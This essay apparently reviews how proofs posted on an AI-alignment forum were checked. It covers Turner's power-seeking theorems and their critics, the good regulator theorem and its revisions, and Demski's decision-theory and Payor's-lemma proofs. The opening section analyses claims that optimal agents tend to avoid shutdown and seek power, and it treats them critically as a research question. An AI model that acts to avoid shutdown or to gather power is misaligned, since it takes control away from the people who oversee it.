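Suppose that one action leads to a terminal state and the other leads to a choice of two doors. Each door leads to its own room with probability 0.9 and to a shared corridor with probability 0.1, and the agent stays wherever it lands. The list for the terminal state has a single 1, while the list for either door has a 0.9 and a 0.1. No relabelling can turn one into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the randomness barely changes the conclusion. With IID uniform rewards, the doors are the better choice with probability 0.65, compared with 2/3 if each door always led to its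 own room.

Ofer made the argument with Pac-Man, the video game the paper had used to illustrate survival. If one ghost moves at random, no policy can guarantee a particular final state, because the ghosts' positions are part of the state. Being eaten, however, leads with certainty to a single "game over" state, so the lists don't match. Turner and his co-authors had written that a corollary "proves" that optimal policies tend to avoid dying immediately in the situation they drew, but that holds only if the ghosts are predictable.

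Turner had written that his results "apply to stochastic MDPs of any finite size". The theorems do allow random environments, but the statement is misleading if few such environments have the required symmetry. Ofer asked for an example in which every transition was random and the main claim applied, but Turner's next reply was about something else.

#### Cycles of a particular length

Requiring an exact match is a problem even without randomness. Suppose one action traps the agent in a loop of three states, while the other lets it choose from 100 terminal states. An agent in the loop spends a third of its time in each state, while an agent in a terminal state spends all its time there. The two don't match, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the loop is almost never the better choice. With IID uniform rewards, the average of the loop's three states beats the best of the 100 terminal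 states only about once in 40,000 draws.

This objection and the one about randomness show that the theorem's sufficient conditions are narrow, but they don't show that power-seeking is rare outside those conditions. In the cases the objections cover, intuition and direct calculation often give the answer Turner wanted without the theorem.

#### The vase

The longest disagreement was about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner claimed that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, because an agent can do strictly more with an intact vase, including breaking it later. Ofer replied that swapping "broken" and "intact" turns every reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind can be in the majority.

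Turner then narrowed the claim to say that most agents will not break the vase immediately. Ofer still didn't see why, and the visible exchange ends with Ofer saying they couldn't follow Turner's diagram.

Turner's narrower claim holds in a small example. Suppose the robot takes two steps and then stops for good, and can break the vase on either step. When γ is near 1, half of all IID reward functions favour ending with a broken vase. But half of those favour keeping it intact during the first step, so only a quarter favour breaking it straight away. If the robot stops after one step instead, half favour breaking it straight away. The share of agents that avoid breaking the vase straight away therefore depends on the details of the room.

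#### What counts as a state

Ofer also argued that the results depend on the description of the environment. Suppose each state includes a log of every action so far. An agent that has eaten candy can then reach a new state at every step, because its log keeps growing. If every state offers the same number of actions, every state leads to the same number of possible futures. With IID rewards, all states then have equal POWER, even though only the description of the environment has changed.

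Turner answered objections of this kind in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He argued that nobody can just declare that shutdown leads to an enormous number of choices, because how the agent encodes states and actions is a fact about the agent. Once that encoding is fixed, what optimal policies tend to do is no longer subjective. This is a good reply to someone who invents states after shutdown, but it also means that the theorems can't be applied to a real system without knowing which situations its reward function can distinguish.

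Turner accepted that the paper should explain its conditions more clearly. He still agreed with Ofer's advice not to cite it as a proof of a core argument about AI risk, but he thought nobody needed to keep repeating that advice. He wrote that the advice had been useful a year earlier, when the work was "a very different paper", and that by 2021 he had hedged his claims more carefully than most authors do.

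### Counting reward functions and predicting agents

Even when every condition holds, getting from "most reward functions" to "this AI system" takes a further argument. Turner and Tadepalli tried to narrow this gap in their 2022 paper by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal and considering any decision procedure whose behaviour changes in the right way when someone changes its parameters. The counting argument had never depended on optimality. An agent that seeks the worst outcome would also wait in two thirds of the candy orbit, because candy is the worst of the three terminal states in only a third of it.

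In a later discussion of that paper, a commenter argued that its result was weaker than it looked because it applies to a collection of agents with different parameters, while a trained system has only one set. Another participant replied that the parameters belonged to the training procedure, not the agent. They concluded that they mostly agreed apart from terminology. The first commenter also observed that the paper's argument fails once training favours some reward functions over others, because it relies on counting them equally.

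Suppose a training procedure produces, 99% of the time, agents that like candy best. The theorem still holds for its orbit, since two thirds of the rearranged procedures would mostly produce agents that wait. But the procedure actually used is in the other third. To predict what its agents will do, we need to know something about training, and the theorem was designed to assume nothing about it.

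The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader version of this criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which separates several claims that arguments about AI risk tend to conflate. Power can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may also pursue far less than it would take to disempower humanity permanently.

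Thorstad reads Turner and colleagues as showing at most that agents will keep options open and avoid shutdown. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. A proof that someone could rearrange a good reward function into many bad ones doesn't show which one a careful designer would choose. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, if we assume so little, convergence holds only for a few values, such as preserving options and current goals and leaving less to chance.

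These criticisms don't identify an invalid step in the proofs, and Turner had already conceded some of them. In June 2021 he wrote that designers are far more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and that getting from power-seeking to misaligned power-seeking "requires more work". But he also wrote in that post that the theory was beginning to explain why alignment is so hard by default. Thorstad's point about designers is a strong objection to that conclusion.

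His complaint that simple reinforcement learning models can't capture a sophisticated mind applies less to the theorems themselves than to their use in predicting what real systems will do. The theorems describe what would be optimal under a given reward function and assume nothing about how an agent would work that out.

Turner later became one of the harshest critics of this use of his work. On 16 May 2023 he added notes to the main posts, describing the 2019 post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that reward functions aren't goals. In reinforcement learning, reward is mainly a signal for adjusting a network during training, and the trained system need not try to obtain it. A theorem about policies that maximise reward may therefore not describe the systems that training produces.

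Turner also records his mistakes on a page of his website. In the first entry, dated July 2022, he writes that he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about reinforcement learning agents before he realised this. The page doesn't mention the result he misinterpreted in 2019 or the conditions that Ofer found missing.

In a later essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that instrumental convergence can't come from the structure of the world alone, so anyone who predicts that AI will seek power has to say something about how AI systems choose their plans. He says he isn't arguing that advanced AI is safe, or that it won't tend to choose dangerous plans.

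## The good regulator theorem: a journal result restated on the forum

Wentworth, Lorell and Turner posted their own theorems online, and readers then looked for mistakes. The good regulator theorem is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. Their proof is valid, but it proves much less than the title claims. About fifty years later, forum users explained the gap and wrote versions of the theorem that come closer to the original claim.

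### What the paper proves

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some random state S. A regulator observes S and makes a response R, which may be partly random, and R and S together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R,S). In one of the paper's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes.

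Conant and Ashby first describe a good regulator as one that keeps the outcome within a set of good outcomes. In the proof, they instead call a regulator optimal if it minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome.

The main step is a lemma that an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in any given state. Suppose a regulator sometimes causes outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state, and z₁ is at least as likely as z₂ overall. It could always lower the entropy by causing z₁ a little more often in that state and z₂ a little less, so it isn't optimal. For example, if these are the only two outcomes and their probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy falls from 0.971 bits to 0.881.

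An optimal regulator can choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves a regulator with exactly one response for each state. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has this form, R = h(S) for some function h.

The abstract claims that such a regulator must be "isomorphic with the system", which normally means that the two have the same structure and each can be recovered from the other. But h can send many states, or even all of them, to the same response. Conant and Ashby knew that "model" could be defined in different ways, and acknowledged that someone could make nearly any claim, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". But they thought their definition was natural enough to be worth stating. They concluded that the brain must model its environment.

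### A good regulator that ignores the system

Suppose a wine merchant has to decide each morning where to keep a bottle. Cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and the outcome is the temperature of the wine.

| Place | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony | Cold | Mild | Hot |
| By the stove | Mild | Hot | Hot |
| Cellar | Mild | Mild | Mild |

The outcome has an entropy of 1.585 bits if the bottle always stays on the balcony, and zero, the lowest possible value, if it always stays in the cellar. A merchant who always keeps it in the cellar is therefore a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense, and the theorem holds because a constant is a function of the weather. But the merchant never has to look outside, and nobody could learn anything about the weather from where the bottle is.

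Another perfect policy is to use the stove on cold days, the balcony on mild days and the cellar on hot ones. This policy does reveal the weather. The two policies are equally simple by Conant and Ashby's criterion, since neither involves chance, but most people would call the first simpler and only the second a model.

Low entropy also doesn't mean a good outcome. If the cellar were always at 40°C, keeping the wine there would still give an entropy of zero, but the wine would spoil.

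### The first public doubts

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote on his blog in 2016 that he had got stuck reading the paper. He complained that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion, so he guessed at the core of the theorem and worked from that.

Five years later, Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that this might be "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His first main objection was that the definition of a model is too weak, because a regulator that receives S and returns it unchanged would count as a model. His second was that Conant and Ashby introduce one problem and solve another. In their first diagram the regulator receives information about the disturbances affecting the system, but in the proof it responds directly to the system's state, so it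 has perfect information and nothing to work out.

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S, but assumes that S can be worked out exactly from X. He noted that the old proof still works and that R is still a function of S. The good regulator therefore behaves as if it works out S from X, discards X and then responds based on S. It needn't do this internally, because the theorem covers only its inputs and outputs.

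He then allowed X to leave some uncertainty about S. To handle this, he replaced minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, which makes the problem easier because the regulator can choose the best response to each observation separately. That choice depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the states given the observation. A regulator with no unnecessary variation will therefore respond in the same way to any two observations with the same posterior.

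### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth wanted a theorem about what happens inside the regulator, so he split its information into two parts. The regulator first sees X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it sees a second input, Y, which determines what kind of decision it faces. It must then choose R using only M and Y.

For example, a walker has to decide whether to buy an umbrella. In the morning the walker sees one of four equally likely signs. A steady barometer means a 20% chance of rain, a west wind means 50%, and a falling barometer and dark clouds both mean 80%. Later the walker passes a shop that sells umbrellas for either $3 or $6. Getting soaked would do $10 of damage, so an umbrella is worth buying if it costs less than $10 times the chance of rain.

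| Chance of rain | Umbrella at $3 | Umbrella at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 50% | Buy | Don't buy |
| 80% | Buy | Buy |

Each chance of rain requires a different plan, so the walker has to remember which of the three it is. But the walker doesn't need to remember whether an 80% chance came from the barometer or the clouds. Remembering the exact sign takes 2 bits on average, while remembering the chance of rain takes 1.5. A walker who wants to decide perfectly and remember as little as possible will therefore store only the posterior.

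The general proof takes a few lines and has the same two parts. If two observations have different posteriors, the best responses to them differ for some value of Y, so M must take a different value for each. If they have the same posterior, the best plan is the same for both, so a regulator that stores as little as possible gives M the same value for both. M therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior, which is much closer to what people normally mean by a model.

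The result follows easily because its assumptions are strong. The second input has to vary enough to separate every pair of posteriors. If the umbrella always cost $6, the walker would do the same thing at a 20% or 50% chance of rain, and would need only one bit of memory to record whether the chance was 80%. The regulator also has to make optimal decisions and store no more information than it needs to make them.

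One commenter was excited by the theorem's possible application to AI and thought it showed that neural networks trained on complicated tasks would build internal models of their environments. Wentworth agreed with the outline but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would take careful setup. The commenter wanted someone to turn the post into a paper. Wentworth offered to help but not to write it, since he thought he had more promising work to do. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to store the minimum amount of information, so the theorem gives a reason to look for models inside networks but doesn't prove that they are there.

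### Entropy, utility and a faulty conversion

Wentworth hadn't counted the original theorem's use of entropy as a problem, but a commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* thought it was a serious one, and that the original was even weaker than Wentworth had suggested. The commenter gave the example of a regulator that tries to keep the streets clean but can't always succeed. If it does nothing, the streets are always full of rubbish, so the outcome has no entropy and the regulator is good by the paper's definition.

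The commenter worried that the hidden random influences in this example might conflict with the paper's assumptions, but the example works without them. Suppose cleaning succeeds on the 70% of days that are calm and fails on windy ones, and the regulator can see the wind. If it always cleans, the outcome has 0.881 bits of entropy. If it never cleans, the outcome is always the same, so the entropy is zero. Another reader replied that "good" only means keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success as minimum entropy. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't justify the title, because most people will read "good" there in its ordinary sense.

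Wentworth defended entropy by describing how to turn any utility problem into an entropy problem. If utility U has an upper limit, subtracting a constant makes it negative everywhere. The outcome can then include −U random coin flips, with a biased coin for any fractional part. Higher utility means fewer flips, so he claimed that minimising the entropy of the flips is the same as maximising expected utility.

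The commenter accepted that this should work without the paper's assumptions of determinism and full information, but still thought the paper was awful because it didn't justify its choice of measure. Wentworth agreed that the original was "still awful" and that its proof didn't cover his construction.

Both had accepted a claim that was too strong. Suppose that action A always gives a utility of −2, and action B gives −1 or −2 with equal probability. A produces two coin flips, which have an entropy of 2 bits. B produces one or two flips, for an average of 1.5 bits, and the uncertainty about the number of flips adds another bit. The total for B is 2.5 bits, so minimising entropy would pick A, even though B is never worse.

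Another commenter worked through the algebra and found that shifting the utilities wasn't enough. They proposed adding a term to the utility that cancels the extra entropy, but the term depends on how probable the regulator makes each outcome. The commenter called this a bit weird and wasn't sure when it could be done. A rougher solution is to multiply all the utilities by a large number before converting them. If the utilities in the example are multiplied by 10, A has an entropy of 20 bits and B has 16, so the ranking is correct. With a finite number of options that differ in expected utility, multiplying by a large enough number always gives the correct ranking, so the original idea was nearly right. The error was an invalid step in a comment and didn't affect the theorems in the post.

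### Correct but trivial

In August 2022 another forum user rewrote the theorem in the notation of decision theory and concluded that it was correct but trivial and not very interesting. The user objected in particular to the paper's use of "isomorphic", because under its definition a constant function is isomorphic to everything. If the state has no effect on the outcome, a regulator can be optimal without knowing the state, and its actions needn't reveal anything about the state.

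*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* extended the charge of triviality to Wentworth's version. Its author, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, argued that the results were a corollary of an earlier theorem Wentworth had used, which states that the posterior is the smallest summary of an observation that keeps everything it reveals about the state. The student had also asked a few engineers about the internal model principle, a related result from control theory. A teacher didn't recognise it and thought nobody knew about it because it was trivial. A reply, apparently Wentworth's, "totally" endorsed the charge of triviality for the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for "my own version".

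Triviality isn't a mathematical fault, and a short proof from reasonable assumptions can be useful. But Conant and Ashby presented their theorem as the foundation of a theoretical neurology, and later authors cited the paper more than 1,700 times. The theorem only rules out needless randomness, so it can't support conclusions about how the brain works.

### Harwood's generalisation

Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the error in the August 2025 natural latents proof, wrote an explanation of the original theorem in November 2024. He had looked for an accessible account and found only summaries that left out the proof, a blog post that tried to reconstruct the argument, and a 44-page primer. He concluded that the theorem was a neat result about random variables and entropy, and that it was better not to think of it as a result about models.

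Wentworth had left open whether his result for uncertain observations also held for minimum entropy. The difficulty is that the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. Suppose the wine merchant can't use the cellar. If the bottle stays on the balcony on mild days, moving it to the stove on cold days reduces the entropy from 1.585 bits to 0.918 bits. If it goes by the stove on mild days, both choices for cold days give 0.918 bits.

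*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) showed that this doesn't prevent a proof. Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to an observation with r₁ and sometimes with r₂. If the rest of its policy is fixed, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always using r₁ or always using r₂ for that observation. Unless these two distributions are the same, the mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator could do better by always using the same response.

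The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior. If the regulator responds to them differently and the difference affects the outcomes, giving both the better response would lower the entropy. A good regulator's response is therefore a function of the posterior, as in Wentworth's version for utility. Harwood stressed that this describes only the regulator's behaviour and doesn't show that it contains a model.

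He also dropped Conant and Ashby's assumption that only one distribution of outcomes has the minimum entropy. His first version assumed that R and S completely determine Z, on the grounds that any extra noise could be treated as part of S. He later removed this assumption and added a footnote explaining that the proof had never needed it.

### Thermostats and feedback

The main objections to Harwood's posts were about whether the theorem describes regulation at all. One commenter couldn't think of a practical system that fitted the setup and listed six problems, including that the setup leaves out time, that the regulator doesn't measure the outcome, and that minimum entropy doesn't specify which outcome to aim for. An ordinary thermostat does measure the outcome it controls, the room temperature, and it needs no model of the weather, the walls or the people inside.

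Harwood replied that the setup could be repeated at each step in time, and that his version allowed for influences the regulator can't observe. He also argued that low entropy is part of most goals. A thermostat could average 25°C by spreading the temperature evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep it in a narrow range. The commenter answered that a thermostat could keep the temperature in an equally narrow range around 40°C. Harwood agreed that the theorem probably wouldn't help anyone build a thermostat, while the commenter thought it was entirely useless. Harwood also agreed that it could have a better name, such as the "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem", but thought it was too late to change it 55 years after publication.

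Under the earlier explanation, the same objection led to a longer argument about feedback. Some readers wanted to draw a new copy of the diagram for each moment, so that the regulator's response could depend on the previous outcome. The objector replied that time is continuous and that the usual causal diagrams can't include loops. Drawing separate steps is a standard approximation that probably works well enough for a thermostat, but it doesn't make the theorem informative. If the regulator's only input is the last temperature reading, the theorem shows only that its response to that reading needn't be random. Wentworth had already written in 2021 that the original result was trivial for feedback control.

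Conant and Ashby considered feedback and dismissed it as primitive. Their example was a cow, which can produce more heat when its blood cools, but normally reacts to cold air on its skin before its blood temperature falls. They argued that a regulator that reacts only after an error occurs can't reduce the error to zero. That may be true, but engineers rely on feedback because it works when they don't know what causes a disturbance.

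Harwood has since written about the internal model principle, which does apply to feedback regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, redefined "model". They acknowledged that many artificial systems perform tasks with no apparent model inside, but proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator in a way that preserves some of Conant and Ashby's intuition. In their conference paper, they credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing earlier that the proof in the 1970 paper didn't support the paper's title.

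### Did anyone check the new proofs?

No one appears to have reported a fault in the main proofs by Wentworth or Harwood. Both proofs are short, and their central steps hold up when worked through, so they are probably sound. The lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because the comments suggest that few readers checked the mathematics. The commenter who wanted a paper based on Wentworth's post admitted to lacking the "mathematical chops" to evaluate it. A newsletter writer drafted a summary that assumed the observation always determines the state, although the post explicitly drops this assumption. Wentworth corrected the summary, and the writer admitted skimming the mathematics. A reader who commented on Harwood's explanation was surprised that the theorem was so weak, but accepted his statement of it because it matched the one in Wentworth's post. Harwood had read that post, so the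 two statements weren't fully independent.

The forum's versions do have small problems. Wentworth assumed that the regulator has a unique best plan, then wrote that his conclusion about memory would hold without this assumption. Whether it does depends on what it means for the best plans to differ. Suppose the west wind signals a 30% chance of rain instead of 50%. At $3 the walker should refuse the umbrella if the chance is 20% but is indifferent if it is 30%. The sets of best choices differ, but never buying is optimal in both cases, so the walker doesn't need to remember whether the chance was 20% or 30%. To rule this out, the theorem needs the stronger condition that, for any two posteriors, there is some value of Y for which no response is best under both.

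The wine merchant example shows two more problems. On cold days the stove and the cellar give the same result, so the merchant could use the stove on cold Mondays and the cellar on other cold days. This policy is optimal and involves no randomness, but the choice depends on more than the weather. It therefore disproves the August 2022 post's claim that the theorem holds for every optimal regulator, not just the simplest ones. The second problem is that Harwood defined unnecessary complexity as needless randomness, which doesn't exclude the Monday rule, but the last step of his proof needs a definition that does. A broader definition, which his argument already uses implicitly, fixes his theorem.

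The proof in Conant and Ashby's paper was fine, but the title was wrong. The first page lists Ashby himself as the person who communicated the paper to the journal, and doesn't indicate whether anyone else refereed it.

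## A Dutch book argument and a probabilistic lemma: two proofs by Abram Demski

Abram Demski, a researcher who was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tends to post arguments before he is sure of them. In January 2019 he published a short note arguing against a standard theory of rational choice, and he replaced it the following year with a more careful version. In 2023 he posted a six-line proof in logic and asked readers to check it.

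### Causal decision theory and the first bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives both rain and dry weather a 60% chance. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so they would lose 20 cents either way. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, but philosophers have used it ever since to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Extending it to beliefs at different times is more controversial. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani accepts the argument for the laws of probability but rejects a similar one for Reflection, a principle that ties your present beliefs to the ones you expect to hold later.

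Demski's target was causal decision theory (CDT), which tells an agent to choose the action that it expects to cause the best results. CDT treats the choice as an intervention, which can't change anything that has already happened. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, so the choice also counts as evidence about the past. For an action a and utility U, the two expectations are

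cdt(a) = E(U | do(a)) and edt(a) = E(U | a).

They differ in a problem called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or run, and Death, who predicts him perfectly, will be waiting wherever he ends up. Given either choice, he is certain to die. But a CDT agent that is equally likely to stay or run thinks Death is equally likely to be in either place, so it estimates that each action has a 50% chance of saving its life.

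In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski (2019) offered this agent two bets. When it makes its choice, it can also pay 1 util (a unit of utility) for a ticket that pays 3 if it survives. It calculates causally that the ticket is worth 1.5, so it buys the ticket. Just after it acts, it is certain that it will die, so it also accepts an offer of 0.5 utils in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 would cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 utils whether or not it survives.

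The agent can foresee this and still takes the first bet, because it will get the second offer either way. When choosing, it calculates causally that it would lose 0.5 utils with the ticket and 1 util without it.

### The cosmic ray objection

Demski warned that he hadn't been rigorous about which decision problems the argument covered. A reader called Diffractor had already objected by email and later restated the objection in the comments.

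Diffractor imagined an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. The agent would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it, which would lower its payoff by another 1,000. So cdt(right) is −10 and edt(right) is −1,010. To exploit this difference with the 2019 bets, a bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. A ticket that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits would make the right path worth +1. The agent would then go right on purpose, so going right would no longer be evidence of a ray, and the CDT and EDT values would no longer differ. Diffractor concluded that the argument worked for Death in Damascus but not for every case where CDT and EDT differ.

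Demski replied by making the bets tiny and changing their order. His first attempt made the agent lose only if it went right. He noticed this wasn't good enough and tried again in the same comment. Suppose the ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a util for a ticket that pays 2 utils if the ray hits and the agent goes right. This ticket is worth about two millionths of a util. While deciding, the agent plans to go left, and the ticket can't pay out if it does, so it sells the ticket for a tenth of a millionth. The agent has lost nine tenths of a millionth of a util, and bets this small don't affect which path it prefers.

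On 13 January 2019 Demski asked in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* how to formalise the argument, what assumptions it needed and where it failed. The only substantial reply came from someone who didn't think they could answer the question but suggested a different game for taking money from CDT agents. Demski worked out a general version of the argument, helped by discussions with several colleagues.

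### The revised bets

The 2020 version keeps the order from the cosmic ray reply. Take any action a that the agent might choose and whose two expectations differ. If edt(a) is the larger, the bookmaker sells a contract that pays U − cdt(a) if the agent does a, and is void otherwise. (If cdt(a) is larger, the signs are reversed.) Before the decision, the agent values the contract at

P(a) · [edt(a) − cdt(a)],

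which is positive. During the decision, the contract looks worthless. If the agent considers doing a, its causal expectation of U − cdt(a) is zero, and if it considers anything else, the contract is void. The bookmaker therefore sells the contract for a small price 2d, buys it back for d, and keeps the difference.

In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time for either choice, and the agent gives itself a 10% chance of taking only the second box. The probability that the million is there is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.108. CDT uses this probability for both choices, so taking one box is worth $108,000 and taking both is worth $109,000, whereas edt(one box) is $990,000.

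A contract a thousandth of the full size is enough. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays $892 when the million is there and costs the agent $108 when it isn't. Beforehand, it is worth 0.1 × (0.99 × 892 − 0.01 × 108), or $88.20, so the agent gladly pays $20. During the decision, the agent uses 10.8% instead of 99%, and 0.108 × 892 − 0.892 × 108 is zero. If the bookmaker then offers $10 for the contract, CDT values the options like this:

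| Choice | Keep the contract | Sell it for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $108,000 | $108,010 |
| Both boxes | $109,000 | $109,010 |

The agent takes both boxes, sells the contract and is $10 poorer. Selling looks better whichever boxes it takes, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know what it will do.

An agent that plans ahead could refuse to pay $20 for a contract it knows it will later sell for $10. The bookmaker can prevent this, as in the 2019 note, by making the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. If the agent hadn't bought the contract, it would later accept $10 to take the other side of it, a deal on which it expects beforehand to lose $78.20. Paying $20 now limits the loss to $10.

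Demski had also heard the objection that between the two offers the agent learns what it is about to do. He answered that the agent makes no new observation, and that if it will want to sell no matter what it learns, it shouldn't have bought.

He no longer presented the argument as a case for EDT. He claimed only that causal and evidential expectations should agree, and he thought another puzzle favoured a version of CDT that met this requirement.

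### The assumption a defender rejects

The contract is worth $88.20 only because the agent gives itself a 10% chance of taking one box. A defender of CDT will reject the 10%. CDT recommends taking both boxes, so an agent that knows it follows CDT should give one-boxing a probability of zero. The contract is then worth nothing, and the agent won't buy it.

Demski agreed that his argument doesn't apply to actions the agent knows it won't take. He thought the defence had a drawback, because an agent that always knows its choice can't reason about Death in Damascus in the usual CDT way. He also argued that real agents are rarely certain what they will do, and that a decision theory's recommendations should be good even for agents that don't follow the theory.

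Alex Mennen, a commenter, asked where the nonzero probability was supposed to come from. Suppose a device overrides the agent's choice 10% of the time and makes it take one box. The agent chooses to take both boxes and sell. When its choice goes through, it loses $10. When the device takes over, it still holds the contract, which now pays $882 on average. Overall it expects to gain

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (882 − 20) = $77.20,

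so this is a profitable trade and not a Dutch book. Mennen argued that if the agent could still choose whether to sell after the device took over, it would keep the contract.

Demski first said he would have to think about it again. He later accepted that such an agent avoids a certain loss, but replied that CDT's advice to the agent is still bad, since CDT ranks taking one box and selling above taking one box and keeping the contract. That may be a fair criticism of CDT, but it is weaker than showing that the agent is certain to lose money.

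Another reader pointed out that buying the contract might change what the agent does later. Demski answered that small enough bets shouldn't have this effect, but conceded that this wasn't completely convincing. He also thought other steps of his proof made similar assumptions, which a more formal version should spell out.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed had devised a similar two-stage case against CDT. An agent can press a button that costs it $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and earns it $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses and bets loses $0.50 either way, but Ahmed argued that CDT recommends both to an agent that thinks the predictor probably expected it to press.

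In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replied that this belief shouldn't last until the end of deliberation. As the agent comes to favour not pressing, it also becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, so it doesn't press and wins the bet. Schwarz allowed that more permissive forms of CDT might still accept the sure loss, though he doubted even that. His reply also applies to Demski's bets. An agent that thinks Newcomb's problem through will lower its 10% towards zero, and the value of the contract will fall with it.

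A related argument was published in a journal. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent following CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book over time. Demski had mentioned in 2019 that Oesterheld was working on similar ideas.

### Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma

Demski's 2023 proof is about agents that cooperate because of what they can work out about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version played once by programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. It isn't obvious that either proof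 exists, since each seems to depend on the other.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the question. Write ⊢x for "the system proves x" and □x for the statement, within the system, that x is provable. Then

if ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if x is provable, then x is true", it can prove x. Let x be "both programs cooperate". If x is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so x is true. The programs' code guarantees this implication, so the system can prove it, and can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.

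Payor's lemma has a slightly different premise:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch takes x to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. The inner part, □x → x, then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. By the lemma, a group cooperates if it would do so after verifying that it is trustworthy.

People and practical AI systems can rarely prove what others will do, so a version for probable beliefs would be much more useful. Löb's theorem fails for such beliefs. Suppose you believe something when you give it a probability above 0.9, and you give snow tomorrow a 1% chance. The statement "if I believe it will snow, it will" is true because you don't believe it will snow, and you can be confident of it. Löb's theorem would then imply that you believe it will snow, which you don't. Demski (2025)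 adds in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that even between provers, a small difference in the strength of their proof systems can break cooperation based on Löb's theorem.

### The probabilistic proof

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* Demski assumed two rules about a system that can talk about its own probabilities p:

- if ⊢a, then ⊢ p(a) = 1
- if ⊢ a → b, then ⊢ p(a) ≤ p(b)

He let B(x) mean p(x) > c, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, and proved that if ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof is short enough to give in full:

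1. ⊢ x → (B(x) → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. ⊢ B(x) → B(B(x) → x), from line 1 and the second rule.
3. ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ B(x) → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ B(B(x) → x), from line 4 and the first rule.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The usual proof gets line 2 from a stronger rule, that anyone who believes a and a → b also believes b. High probability doesn't satisfy this rule. Suppose b implies a, p(a) is 0.91 and p(b) is 0.82. Then a → b has probability 0.09 + 0.82 = 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, you believe a and a → b but not b. Demski noticed that line 2 doesn't need the stronger rule, because x logically implies B(x) → x, so x can't be more probable than B(x) → x.

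Every line follows from the two rules, but Demski was less sure about the rules themselves. Even a system that gives everything a probability of 1 satisfies them, so he suggested two more axioms to make p behave like a probability. He didn't know whether all four were consistent with each other. Sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 0.5" can lead to paradoxes in such systems, and he called his theorem "only very limited evidence" that the lemma would hold for sensible ones.

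### Kumar's follow-up

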